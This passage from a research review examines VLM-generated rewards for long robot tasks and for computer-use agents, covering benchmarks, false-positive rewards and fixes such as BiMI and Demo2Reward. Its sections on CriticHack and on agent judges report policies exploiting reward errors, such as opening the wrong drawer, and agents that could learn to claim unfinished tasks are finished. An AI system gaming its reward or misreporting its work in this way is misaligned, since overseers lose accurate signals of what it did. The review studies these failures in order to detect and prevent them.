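| First round, red car | 5/12 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Second round, aeroplane | 6/12 | – | 9/12 |
| Second round, red car | 5/12 | – | 8/12 |

Grana's weights helped in all four comparisons, leading to 31 successes in 48 trials in total, compared with 21 for equal weights. If the trials are independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty, so the evidence for a benefit is moderate. The second round is a better test of the scores themselves because all the new recordings were successes, so the final outcome could not show which actions in them to copy.

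None of these trials compares Grana with and without pretraining. They suggest that an adapted model can help a policy on a long task, but they don't show that the short tasks contributed. The errors on the 50 held-out tasks give some indirect evidence that they did, because reward models with lower errors there led to equal or higher success on the star and tube tasks. Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate rewards led to better policies, but on short tasks.

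The clearest improvement on a long task came from using the scores to choose a robot's actions rather than to train its policy. The robot had to mount four wheels on a toy tractor, fasten them with a drill, flip the body and set the tractor upright. While the policy ran, a smaller version of Grana, adapted to this task, checked for stalled progress or skipped subtasks. When it detected either, the policy, which can also predict video, proposed four action sequences, each with a short video of its expected outcome. The robot carried out the one with the highest progress score. It completed 9 of 10 assemblies this way and 2 of 10 without it. The difference is hard to attribute to luck, but the trial didn't include another scorer for comparison.

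### Online learning in an unfamiliar simulator

*Large Reward Models* tests rewards during online learning, in a simulator that was not used to train the reward models. The training data came from 24 sources, including real robots, people handling objects and other simulators. Each video supplied 11 frames, labelled by elapsed time from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers trained three separate versions of Qwen3-VL, one to estimate progress, one to judge completion and one to pick which of two frames is closer to the goal. Each model receives at most the current frame, an earlier one and the first one, so it has little access to the episode's history.

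The policy was π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, already fine-tuned by imitation. For each reward, it practised with PPO for 30 rounds on ManiSkill3 tasks, which the paper describes as long-horizon. In the March 2026 version of the paper, these are the success rates over 320 simulated environments:

| Reward during practice | Success |
|---|---|
| No practice | 56.9% |
| Robometer | 56.6% |
| RoboReward | 59.1% |
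| Large Reward Models, progress | 60.0% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 60.3% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 60.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 66.9% |

The best of the three new rewards raised the number of successes from 182 to 195. If the episodes are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +12 percentage points. All three rewards improved on the starting policy, but none by a margin that rules out chance. Even the simulator's reward, which uses exact information about the objects, added only ten points in 30 rounds, so the experiment had little room to show differences between rewards. The paper reports one success rate for the whole benchmark and doesn't separate shorter tasks from longer ones.

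The results also show that progress error and policy success can be only loosely related. In a separate test, the progress model had an RMSE of 0.395. Always answering 0.5 would have given a lower error, 0.316, if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 levels. Yet in ManiSkill3, the same model scored a successful attempt above a failed one about 87% of the time, compared with 66% for the completion model. The policy trained on completion judgements still did at least as well as the one trained on progress estimates.

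In a real-robot experiment, researchers used the completion model to select training data. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations tried 60 times to put a toy giraffe in a bowl, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that the completion model classified as successful. Successes rose from 23 to 31 out of 60, though this improvement could also be partly luck. The task is short, with one object to move and a 30-second limit.

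### Tasks across a whole house

Robots that move around a house face longer tasks, such as finding a mug somewhere and picking it up. For these, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, developed a method called VLLR that uses a VLM's rewards only at the start of training:

1. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turns the instruction into an ordered list of subgoals. It also receives a scene graph, a structured description of the rooms and objects in the house.
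2. At each step, Amazon's Nova Pro, a VLM, compares the latest two observations with the subgoals and estimates progress on the whole task.
3. After the episode, a filter sets isolated high values to 0. In the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, it removes the 0.9.
4. The reward is the amount by which progress exceeds its previous best in the episode.
5. For 200,000 steps, this reward trains only the value function, the part of PPO that predicts future reward.
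6. The policy then practises for 20 to 50 million steps without the VLM. It gets a reward of 10 for true success, which the simulator reports, and a small reward at each step for self-certainty, meaning that it strongly prefers some actions to others.

Without the filter, a single incorrect score of 0.9 would block later rewards. The short warm-up is meant to save money and time, because at GPT-6's speed and price in the red-car test, 200,000 scores would take 96 days to produce one at a time and cost about $22,000.

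It is not obvious why this warm-up should help. A value function trained on gains in progress predicts how much progress remains. With little discounting, its estimates should therefore fall as the robot nears the goal, whereas estimates for a reward given only at success should rise. The value function therefore has to unlearn part of the warm-up, although it may still have learned which image features matter.

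The comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same pretrained policy, SPOC, using only the success reward. The tests used the CHORES benchmark, in simulated houses that were not part of the training. Yong and colleagues removed the VLM warm-up on three of the six tasks:

| Task | SPOC, no practice | FLaRe | VLLR without the VLM | VLLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% | 87.6% |
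| Find an object and pick it up | 14.0% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 70.7% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% | – | 97.0% |
| Visit every room | 40.5% | 60.9% | – | 68.3% |
| Find an object by comparison, such as the largest apple | – | 66.3% | – | 67.4% |
| Find an object by its use, such as something to sit on | – | 79.7% | 89.7% | 90.1% |

The VLM added 0.4 points for finding an object by its use, 0.9 points for finding an object and 1.5 points for finding it and picking it up. On the task where the paper reports its headline gain of 56 points over the pretrained policy, FLaRe already gained 51, so most of that gain comes from practice with the success reward. The VLM's contribution is a little clearer on a measure that also counts how directly the robot completes the task, where it added 1.1 to 2.8 points. The VLM warm-up without self-certainty also improved on FLaRe, by 2 to 9 points,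 so the warm-up and self-certainty seem to provide much of the same benefit.

During training, the language model receives a description of the entire house, including parts that the robot has not seen, so Yong and colleagues' claim that these gains do not depend on privileged information about the environment is true only of the finished policy. In a real home, someone would have to map the rooms and objects before training. Yong and colleagues also chose Nova Pro after comparing several models on recordings from this benchmark, where Qwen tended to report completion too early and CLIP's scores did not follow progress.

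The self-certainty reward may become a problem on longer tasks because its total can grow with the time limit, while the success reward stays fixed. A policy that gives one of its 20 actions a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly has a self-certainty of about 2. With the paper's weight of 0.1, fifty such steps earn as much as succeeding, before discounting.

### Which of these results are zero-shot

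A reward can be zero-shot even though its policy has had plenty of training on the task. The policy experiments differ in what each part received:

| Experiment | What the reward had from the target task | What the policy had |
|---|---|---|
| Grana, star and tubes | Subtask descriptions | A cloned policy and 45 or 50 of its attempts |
| Grana, aeroplane and red car | Subtask list and 100 labelled attempts | 20 demonstrations and 12 new recordings per round |
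| Large Reward Models, ManiSkill3 | The instruction | Earlier imitation training and 30 rounds of practice |
| VLLR, CHORES | The instruction, a scene graph and the true success signal | Earlier imitation training and 20 to 50 million steps of practice |

Grana's rewards for the star and tubes and the rewards in *Large Reward Models* are zero-shot. VLLR's progress scores also need no examples from the task, but its policy learns mainly from the simulator's reward. The policy results with zero-shot rewards are either on short tasks, small enough to be chance, or largely due to another reward. Grana's best scores and policies on long tasks depend on adaptation.

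The reward of Yang and colleagues needs only a single video of the task to adapt, and it worked well for folding a shirt. The strongest evidence from trained policies that a reward can work on held-out long tasks still comes from Chen and colleagues, who used 18 RLBench tasks. They had trained their reward model on other tasks, many of them single steps. However, they started the policy from demonstrations of each task and used measured failures to correct the reward during practice.

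## Whether errors in the reward mislead the policy

Even the reward models that transfer best to long tasks misjudge some frames, and a long episode contains many frames. Suppose a model checks every frame of an unfinished task and wrongly reports success with probability ε. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in T frames is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a vision-language model has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting success on each frame, independently of the others, a false success appears in 26% of 300-frame episodes and 95% of 3,000-frame episodes. Keeping that share to 5% requires an error rate of at most one frame in 5,800 for the shorter episodes and one in 58,000 for the longer ones. False successes matter most when the first reported success ends the episode or triggers a bonus. Missed successes usually do less harm, because a finished task tends to stay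 finished. A model that misses half of all successful frames would miss ten in a row only about one time in a thousand.

Judging only the end of each episode avoids this accumulation, but real successes are rarer on long tasks. Suppose the model recognises every success and wrongly rewards 1% of failed episodes. If the policy completes each subtask half the time, about 7% of rewarded episodes are failures when the task has three subtasks, and about 91% are when it has ten. With the same error rates, the policy therefore learns mostly from false rewards on the longer task.

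### Errors that a policy can repeat

In practice, errors cluster in neighbouring frames. If the same 0.1% of wrong frames came in runs of 30, the chance of a false success would be about 1% in 300 frames and 10% in 3,000. But clustered errors usually have a cause, such as an arm position that hides the drawer, and a policy can learn to reproduce that cause. Random errors largely average out over many episodes because they affect all behaviour about equally. A systematic error raises the reward for one behaviour, which then becomes more frequent, so the error rate measured before training no longer applies.

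The wording of the instruction can also cause systematic errors. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how paraphrasing an instruction can lead to contradictory rewards for the same trajectory. Training normally uses one wording throughout, so a poor choice would mislead the policy in every episode.

Repeating a judgement helps only against random errors. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train policies inside a learned model that generates video of the results of a robot's actions. They warn that a policy may find sequences that look plausible but could not really happen, and that the VLM wrongly classifies as successes. Whenever the VLM classifies a video as a success, they generate it again from the same actions with different random noise, and drop the attempt if the VLM classifies the new video as a failure.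 If each video independently has a 10% chance of being a false success, both versions pass only 1% of the time. But if the VLM always mistakes a nearly closed drawer for a closed one, two videos of a nearly closed drawer will both pass.

### False rewards in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic study of these errors. It used three games with sparse rewards: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft; and a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to visit objects in a given order. An expert walkthrough divided each game into instructions, and the agent received extra reward when its behaviour resembled the current instruction. One reward model, Pixl2R, compared the instruction with the current image, and the other, ELLM-, compared it with changes along the trajectory.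 Both used cosine similarity and VLMs fine-tuned on expert play.

They suspected two faults in this similarity score. The first, which they call state entanglement, is that the score reflects shared words rather than the resulting state. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are similar sentences with very different outcomes. The second, composition insensitivity, is that the score stays high when the agent completes only part of an instruction or does the parts in the wrong order. An agent told to pick up a tool and fix a machine may therefore earn the reward just for picking up the tool.

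The study tested four hypotheses:

1. Both faults exist. The researchers altered matching pairs of trajectories and instructions by reversing the trajectory, negating the instruction, swapping the order of two parts or cutting one part. The altered pairs still received high scores.
2. False positive rewards are common during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards across large parts of the map, even for falling off cliffs. In MiniGrid, the models also missed many real successes, probably because its abstract shapes look unlike the images on which VLMs train.
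3. Without any treatment of these errors, VLM rewards do worse than an exploration reward. The comparison was with DEIR, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar observations.
4. False positives do more harm than false negatives. To test this, the researchers added errors to a perfect reward.

The VLM rewards did worse than the third hypothesis required. Both scored below DEIR in all three games, and also below PPO with only the game's own sparse reward, so adding them made agents learn less.

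The evidence for the fourth hypothesis is weaker than it looks. The false-negative version removed rewards for a percentage of subgoals, while the false-positive version added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. A map usually has far more locations than subgoals. With 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 each, an error rate of 10% would add 10 points of false reward but remove only 1 point of true reward. The agents with false positives learned less, but this could be partly because they faced more total error.

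Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, in which the reward serves as an estimate of the future return. Wrongly marking an instruction as complete makes the agent seem closer to the goal than it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 150 steps from a reward of 1 is worth 0.22, but it would seem worth 0.61 if the agent appeared to be 50 steps away. Overestimates raise the upper bound on how far the policy can fall short of the best one, while underestimates leave that bound unchanged. A higher bound allows worse policies, but training won't necessarily produce them.

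### How much BiMI recovers

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), makes the reward rarer in two ways. First, the agent gets a single reward for each instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold q. The researchers set q using correct pairs of trajectories and instructions, so that a chosen share of these pairs passes. Second, the reward shrinks if the model reports success too often:

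reward = max(1 − f, 0) if the similarity is at least q, and 0 otherwise.

Here f is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the instruction seemed complete. If "climb the ladder" passes the threshold at 40% of those time steps, the reward for it falls from 1 to 0.6.

Calibrating q guarantees only that most correct pairs pass. It does not limit how many incorrect pairs pass, because it does not use them. The frequency penalty is meant to reduce the reward for those incorrect pairs, but it can also reduce the reward for an instruction that the agent actually completes often.

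These are the scores, with higher values being better:

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
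| ELLM- with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved on the uncorrected VLM rewards by an average of 67% for Pixl2R and 22% for ELLM-, but those uncorrected rewards were worse than having none. Compared with the game's reward alone, BiMI helped clearly in MiniGrid and slightly in Montezuma's Revenge, but roughly halved agents' scores in Crafter. Adding DEIR produced a large gain in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination beat DEIR alone by more than 50%. Adding the VLM reward to DEIR made almost no difference in MiniGrid and made the agent worse in Crafter.

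*MARVL* (2026), a later paper that proposes a competing method, also says that BiMI has not effectively solved the false-positive problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration. They also used compact, CLIP-style models that are much weaker than current VLMs, so the size of the effect may differ in newer systems.

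### Revising the prompt with demonstrations

Newer models can produce the same failure. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut over a peg, using only success judgements from Qwen3-VL. The predicted reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The VLM often classified the attempt as successful as soon as the robot picked up the nut, so the policy could get the reward without fitting the nut over the peg.

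Their method, Demo2Reward, keeps the VLM unchanged and rewrites its instruction before the policy starts to practise:

1. A person provides a few successful demonstrations and labels when each one succeeds.
2. The system cuts each demonstration off at every time step. A demonstration with 100 steps therefore gives 100 clips, most of which show an unfinished task.
3. A second VLM receives the current instruction, a demonstration and examples of wrong judgements, and proposes a new instruction.
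4. The system tests the new instruction on all the clips and keeps it if the score below improves.
5. It repeats this for 100 rounds, starts again several times, and uses the best instruction for the whole of training.

The score is

TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of successful clips that it correctly accepts. One extra percentage point of false positives costs as much as missing every success. An instruction that always leads to the answer "no" therefore scores 1.00, very close to the maximum of 1.01, and the search can get stuck there. This is why it has to start again several times.

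On three demonstrations of placing a can, the revised instruction lowered the false-positive rate from 26.1% to zero and the true-positive rate from 100% to 68.8%. If successes are missed at random, the policy needs only about 45% more of them to receive the same number of rewards. The false-positive rate could be higher on new episodes, because the search used these same clips to choose the instruction. The unfinished clips also come only from successful demonstrations, so they show the robot stopping too early but never picking up the wrong object or dropping the right one.

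Policies trained with the revised instructions did much better than those trained with the original prompt. On four simulated MetaWorld tasks, success rose by up to 40%, and on one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it came close to the result with true rewards. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20% higher, similar to the rate with a hand-defined success test, though these figures average only three runs. Demonstrations also helped the policies learn.

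Some of the revised instructions were factually wrong. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceived it that way when the gripper was next to it. The wording worked with the model under those conditions, but Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the instructions may stop working if the camera view or lighting changes.

A stricter threshold is a simpler alternative. *VLAW* (2026) found direct yes-or-no answers from its fine-tuned VLM too optimistic, and counted an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 trajectories that the researchers had labelled by hand, but a stricter threshold can't correct errors that the model makes with high confidence.

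Both methods produce sparse rewards, so they suit only tasks that the starting policy sometimes completes.

### Whether lower error gives better policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by testing it on recordings, and some evidence supports this. For example, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and policy success. However, they compared checkpoints from the training of a reward model, along with the model it started from, on three simulated tasks. Later checkpoints are probably better in most respects, so the correlation is little help in choosing between two finished models that make different kinds of error. On real robots, the more accurate of two reward models also led to more successful policies on two tasks.

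*Grana* found a similar pattern with four reward models, but it tested only two short tasks, with 20 and 12 trials per policy, so a few successes could change the ranking. The paper concludes only that progress error can help researchers decide which models to test first in policy training, and the evidence supports that use.

In Gumbsch and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that was more accurate on recordings led to fewer successful policies. RoboReward 8B was more accurate on its own benchmark than the Qwen3-VL model from which it was trained. But on the four MetaWorld tasks, the original Qwen3-VL led to some successful policies, while RoboReward led to almost none. The simulated images may have been too different from RoboReward's training data, and the two models also gave their judgements in different formats.

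The two rankings can differ for good reasons. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward may be useful without being calibrated, and that a well-calibrated one may still be too sparse, noisy or expensive for control. Suppose a model gives every failed episode 0.2 and every success 0.4. These scores are far from the correct values of 0 and 1, but a policy trained on them would still learn the right behaviour because success always earns more. Similarly, the progress model in *Large Reward Models* had a large error, but its policy did about as well as the others. Conversely, an accurate model can be too slow to guide training, like GPT-6, or too coarse, as RoboReward's five-point scale would be on a ten-part task.

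### Opening the wrong drawer

The most direct test so far is *CriticHack*, by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), who are a different group from the developers of HIL-SERL. They fine-tuned a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. They then used the simulator to check what the policy did. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if it opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the requested task.

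Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points after 40 rounds of practice, measured on 512 starting positions:

| Reward during practice | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
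| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A researcher who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. Luo and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 overall, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but only 0.54 when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer ones. These made up about 17% of failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure. In most of the other failures the robot made little progress, and Robometer easily distinguished these from successes.

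Robometer's scores seem to reflect the action but not which drawer the instruction means. When the researchers asked for the upper drawer instead, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

The policy learned both behaviours because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores above average. For training with a penalty β on departing from the initial policy π₀, the best possible policy has a known form. It produces each trajectory τ with probability proportional to

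π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β),

where r(τ) is the reward. If the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, so both should increase.

A rough estimate of the effect assumes that every attempt has the mean score of its group, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. With β = 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. These changes are close to the measured ones, although this β is only an illustrative choice.

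In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a similar decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted before training which of three arrangements would lead the policy to stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, while in the other two they disappeared. Across another set of drawer experiments, the change in wrong-drawer failures correlated at 0.80 with the gap between their mean score and the overall mean, but at only 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures. Tests on recordings can therefore predict what a policy will learn, but they need to use the policy's own attempts and compare competing kinds of failure.

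The same effect appeared on a real robot. In 120 trials per reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training in simulation with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal.

To fix this, the researchers move every object the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position in the simulator, re-render the images and score those. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, because that drawer hasn't moved in the new images. This prevented the increase on both tasks and needed no labels, but it only works for training in simulation. It would also need changes for longer tasks, where a robot may have to move objects the instruction doesn't mention.

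### What changes on longer tasks

The drawer and stacking tasks each need only one skill, but the explanation suggests that long tasks are more vulnerable to reward errors. If nearly all attempts at a ten-part task fail early, the average score is low, so a failed attempt that looks half complete can score well above it. Training then makes the behaviour in that attempt more frequent, which is useful if the robot really completed five subtasks but harmful if it put the object in the wrong drawer and carried on.

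Checking for such failures in advance also becomes harder. Luo and colleagues' check requires someone to label between 120 and 512 attempts by the initial policy by outcome. If that policy reaches the eighth subtask once in a thousand attempts, 512 attempts will more often than not contain no example of a reward error there. The policy may encounter the error only after it has learned the first seven subtasks.

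Software agents provide some evidence about longer sequences of decisions. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained an agent to edit videos by calling tools, and rewarded it for both the final result and the quality of each step. After 30 updates, the reward for individual steps continued to rise while the reward for the result fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often never delivered an edit. By the end, 44.1% of its attempts ran out of time or turns, compared with 0.3% for an agent rewarded only for the result.

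Gradually reducing the weight of the step reward to zero mostly fixed this. On three kinds of editing task, the average score was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 with the outcome reward alone. On the fourth, which involves fine cuts, the score improved by 0.141 over the untrained agent, compared with 0.050 for the outcome reward alone. The step reward therefore helped early in training and did harm later. The same schedule could work for a robot only if something else measures the outcome reliably and the policy succeeds often enough to learn from that outcome by the time the step reward reaches zero.

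## Which task features make the generated reward more or less reliable

The reward errors that a policy learns to exploit usually come from features of the task, such as a drawer that hides its contents or two steps that look the same. If researchers knew which features cause most errors, they could judge before training whether a generated reward suits a task. A clean test would change one feature and keep the robot, the objects and the reward model the same. Few experiments do this, and long tasks tend to combine several difficult features, so a poor score on a long task rarely shows which one caused it.

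### Results that the last image doesn't show

A reward model can recognise a kneeling robot or a folded shirt from one image, but an image won't show an object inside a closed drawer or a setting that a software agent changed three windows earlier. Researchers can test whether visibility of the result matters more cleanly with software agents than with robots. Software agents leave a text record of their actions as well as screenshots, so researchers can remove either one and keep everything else the same.

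Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had 27 VLMs judge whether 1,019 recorded runs had succeeded, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The runs covered websites, phones and desktop computers and lasted up to 100 steps. Each model received the instruction, the last five screenshots, and the agent's actions and stated reasoning at every step. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. The researchers then changed parts of the input for twelve of the models:

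| Change to the input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| No text record | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Actions without the agent's reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Three screenshots instead of five | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen made no consistent difference, presumably because the text already covered the earlier steps. Asking the same model again, with some randomness in its answers, also changed 6–9% of verdicts, so the effect of the screenshots is no larger than ordinary noise. Because the runs and models stayed the same, the loss is good evidence that a judge needs information from earlier in the run. It was several times larger on websites, where the final screens often don't show what the agent typed. A robot writes no text record of its steps, so its reward model has to recover that information from earlier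 images.

A drawback of the text record is that the agent earning the reward also writes it. Two-thirds of all wrong verdicts marked an unfinished task as complete, typically because the agent claimed to have finished. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the shopping cart. The GPT-4o judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. An agent in training could learn to claim that it has finished when it hasn't. The text record may therefore make a judge more accurate on recordings but still lead to a poor reward for reinforcement learning.

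Mistakes that are visible only on the screen are also harder to catch. On 284 difficult runs, Sun and colleagues found that judges missed more failures in which the agent misread the screen or took a wrong action than failures of planning, which show up in the text. The best accuracy on these runs was 69.7%, about what a judge would get by always answering "failed".

Showing the judge more of the current page helps only a little. Lù and colleagues gave a judge based on GPT-4o mini a screenshot, a text version of the page's structure, both, or neither. In all four cases, 61% to 65% of the runs it accepted were real successes. It recognised 74% of real successes with neither, 86% with the text version alone, and 82% with both.

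Another approach is to let the judge gather more evidence. *AJ-Bench* (2026) evaluates judges that can use tools and act in the environment, for example to open a file whose contents the last screen doesn't show. A robot could similarly open the drawer to check, though this takes time and may disturb the result. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports that a judge made of several cooperating models was the first to match or surpass rule-based rewards in online training of computer-use agents. This claim comes from the judge's developers, but it suggests that generated rewards can be useful despite hidden state when the software lets the judge find the relevant evidence.

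### Prerequisites and look-alike steps

RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND was larger on tasks with strict prerequisites. This may be because the scene can still end up looking finished when a robot skips a prerequisite.

A related problem is that the same image can belong to two stages of a correct execution. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that handles a pot's lid in the first and fourth steps. In between, it moves a pumpkin from the pot to a plate, so an image shows the fourth step rather than the first if the pumpkin is on the plate.

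Zhang, Qian and colleagues' benchmark has 3,325 images from 240 robot recordings. A model receives one image and a demonstration of the whole task, given either as key images or as a list of written steps, and estimates how complete the task is. The average rank correlation between GPT-5's estimates and true progress was 0.89 with key images and 0.56 with written steps. The team attributes the difference to the written list not showing the state after each step, so the model has to work out where an object, such as a pumpkin, should be. This is plausible, but written steps also give the model no picture to match, and the benchmark doesn't report results for look-alike steps separately.

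Repetition should matter less if the scene shows how many repetitions are complete. When a robot moves six cups from a table to a shelf, the cups left on the table show its progress. When it has to stir a pot six times, or put six objects in a drawer and close the drawer after each one, a single image may not show its progress. None of these experiments compares the two situations.

### How LOOM scores a video

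*Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model called NimCritic and LOOM, the most relevant benchmark for how the number of subtasks affects reliability. LOOM contains 171 videos with one subtask and 129 with several. The videos with several subtasks average 3.31 subtasks and 51 seconds.

The reference labels come from a credit system. A subtask consists of consecutive operations on one object, and each type of action has a fixed weight based on how long it usually takes. A successful action earns its full weight, an unsuccessful attempt on an object temporarily earns half, and an action that undoes earlier work cancels the credit for that work. Suppose grasping has weight 1, carrying 2 and placing 1. A robot that has grasped and carried an object has 3 of 4 points, so its progress is 0.75. If it then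 drops the object where it started, its progress returns to zero. A VLM proposes the actions and their times, and people check the times in every LOOM video.

Xu and colleagues report four measures:

- The forward rank correlation compares the order of the model's scores with the order of the reference labels. Unlike the order metric used for GVL, it expects scores to fall when the robot loses progress.
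- For the reversed rank correlation, the model scores the video played backwards. The researchers put these scores back in the original order and compare them with the same labels. A model that just adds a little progress every second gets about 1 forwards and −1 reversed on a smooth video.
- The combined score is 2fr / (f + r), where f is the forward and r the reversed correlation. If one of them is zero or they have opposite signs, the combined score is zero. It stays close to the lower of two positive values, so 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18.
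- Terminal success accuracy is the share of videos for which the model correctly decides whether the task is complete. Longer videos count for more in all four measures.

### More subtasks

The table shows the combined scores of six methods. RynnValue estimates the time left until completion, and LRM scores each frame separately. For the last column, Gemini 3.8 Flash first divided each video into subtasks.

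| Method | One subtask | Several subtasks | Several subtasks, video divided first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GVL with GPT-6 Sol | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Robometer | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| RynnValue | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| LRM | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| NimCritic | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

On longer tasks, Robometer's combined score fell from 0.44 to 0.00 because its reversed correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01. A reversed correlation of +0.01 would have given a combined score of 0.02. The forward correlation only fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Robometer could therefore still follow a task with several subtasks moderately well, but it no longer recognised the same work being undone. The test may exaggerate this weakness, because a long video played backwards shows the robot undoing every subtask in exact reverse order, which looks stranger than most real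 setbacks.

GVL scores frames in shuffled order, and the benchmark uses the same scores for both directions, so the reversed test does not apply to it and forward correlation is the fairer comparison. GVL's forward correlation was 0.05 higher on videos with several subtasks than on the other videos with Gemini, and 0.01 lower with GPT-6 Sol. Of the eight specialised reward models other than NimCritic, six did worse on videos with several subtasks and two did about equally well. General-purpose models seem to handle additional subtasks better, but the two sets of videos are different, so differences in objects, robots or camera angles could also explain the result.

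One possible reason for the decline is that errors accumulate, because NimCritic's estimate for each part of a video depends on its estimate for the part before. On one video of a robot closing a carton, the researchers shifted the earlier estimate by 2, 5 or 10 percentage points in either direction, 5.7 on average. The new predictions moved by 5.5 points on average, so almost all of the error carried over. Without special training on such shifts, the predictions moved by 8.8 points. Once the video has been divided into subtasks, NimCritic starts each one at zero, which prevents an error from carrying over into the next subtask's own score.

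Software judges also seem to do worse on tasks with several subtasks. In Lù and colleagues' tests, 94.6% of the runs that a GPT-4o judge accepted on simple office tasks were real successes, compared with 63.0% on a harder set that combines several subtasks. The agents' lower success rate on the harder set could explain the entire decline. Experts counted only about 15% of the harder runs as successes. At that rate, if a judge accepted 80% of successes and 8% of failures, about 64% of the runs it accepted would be real successes. If 65% of runs succeeded, the figure for the same judge would be about 95%. When *OSReward* applied its judges to other benchmarks, false acceptances were concentrated in long runs, but failed runs also tend to be longer.

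### Whether long videos are easier to rank

Dividing the videos into subtasks first raised every score in the table, often by a large amount. RynnValue went from 0.17 to 0.86, and NimCritic's own score from 0.55 to 0.95. The models and videos were the same, so the division caused the improvement. This supports the view that long tasks need scoring by subtask, but the models are worse at judging progress than the higher scores suggest.

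After each model has scored the separate subtasks, the system joins the scores in order and weights each subtask by its duration. Joining them already puts much of the video in the right order. Suppose a video has K equally long subtasks and progress rises steadily. A model gives full credit for every finished subtask but random scores within the current one. Its expected rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 1/K².

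The rank correlation is 0 for one subtask, 0.89 for three and 0.99 for ten, even though the model has no information about progress within a subtask. A high rank correlation is therefore easier to achieve on longer videos once someone has marked the subtasks. This probably explains part of why NimCritic scores 0.67 on videos with one subtask and 0.95 on videos divided into several.

The division also uses the complete video, so a robot couldn't use this method to get rewards during an episode. The division doesn't have to be very accurate, however. Gemini's boundaries had an F1 score of only 0.41 against the human ones. To count as a match, a boundary had to be within 5% of a typical subtask's length from a human one, or about 0.8 seconds for a 15-second subtask.

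NimCritic has advantages over the other models on LOOM. Its developers built the benchmark, and it was trained on labels that follow the same credit system. At least 242 of the 300 videos come from datasets that also supplied its training videos, so its training data probably included many of the same robots and camera positions, though not necessarily the same videos.

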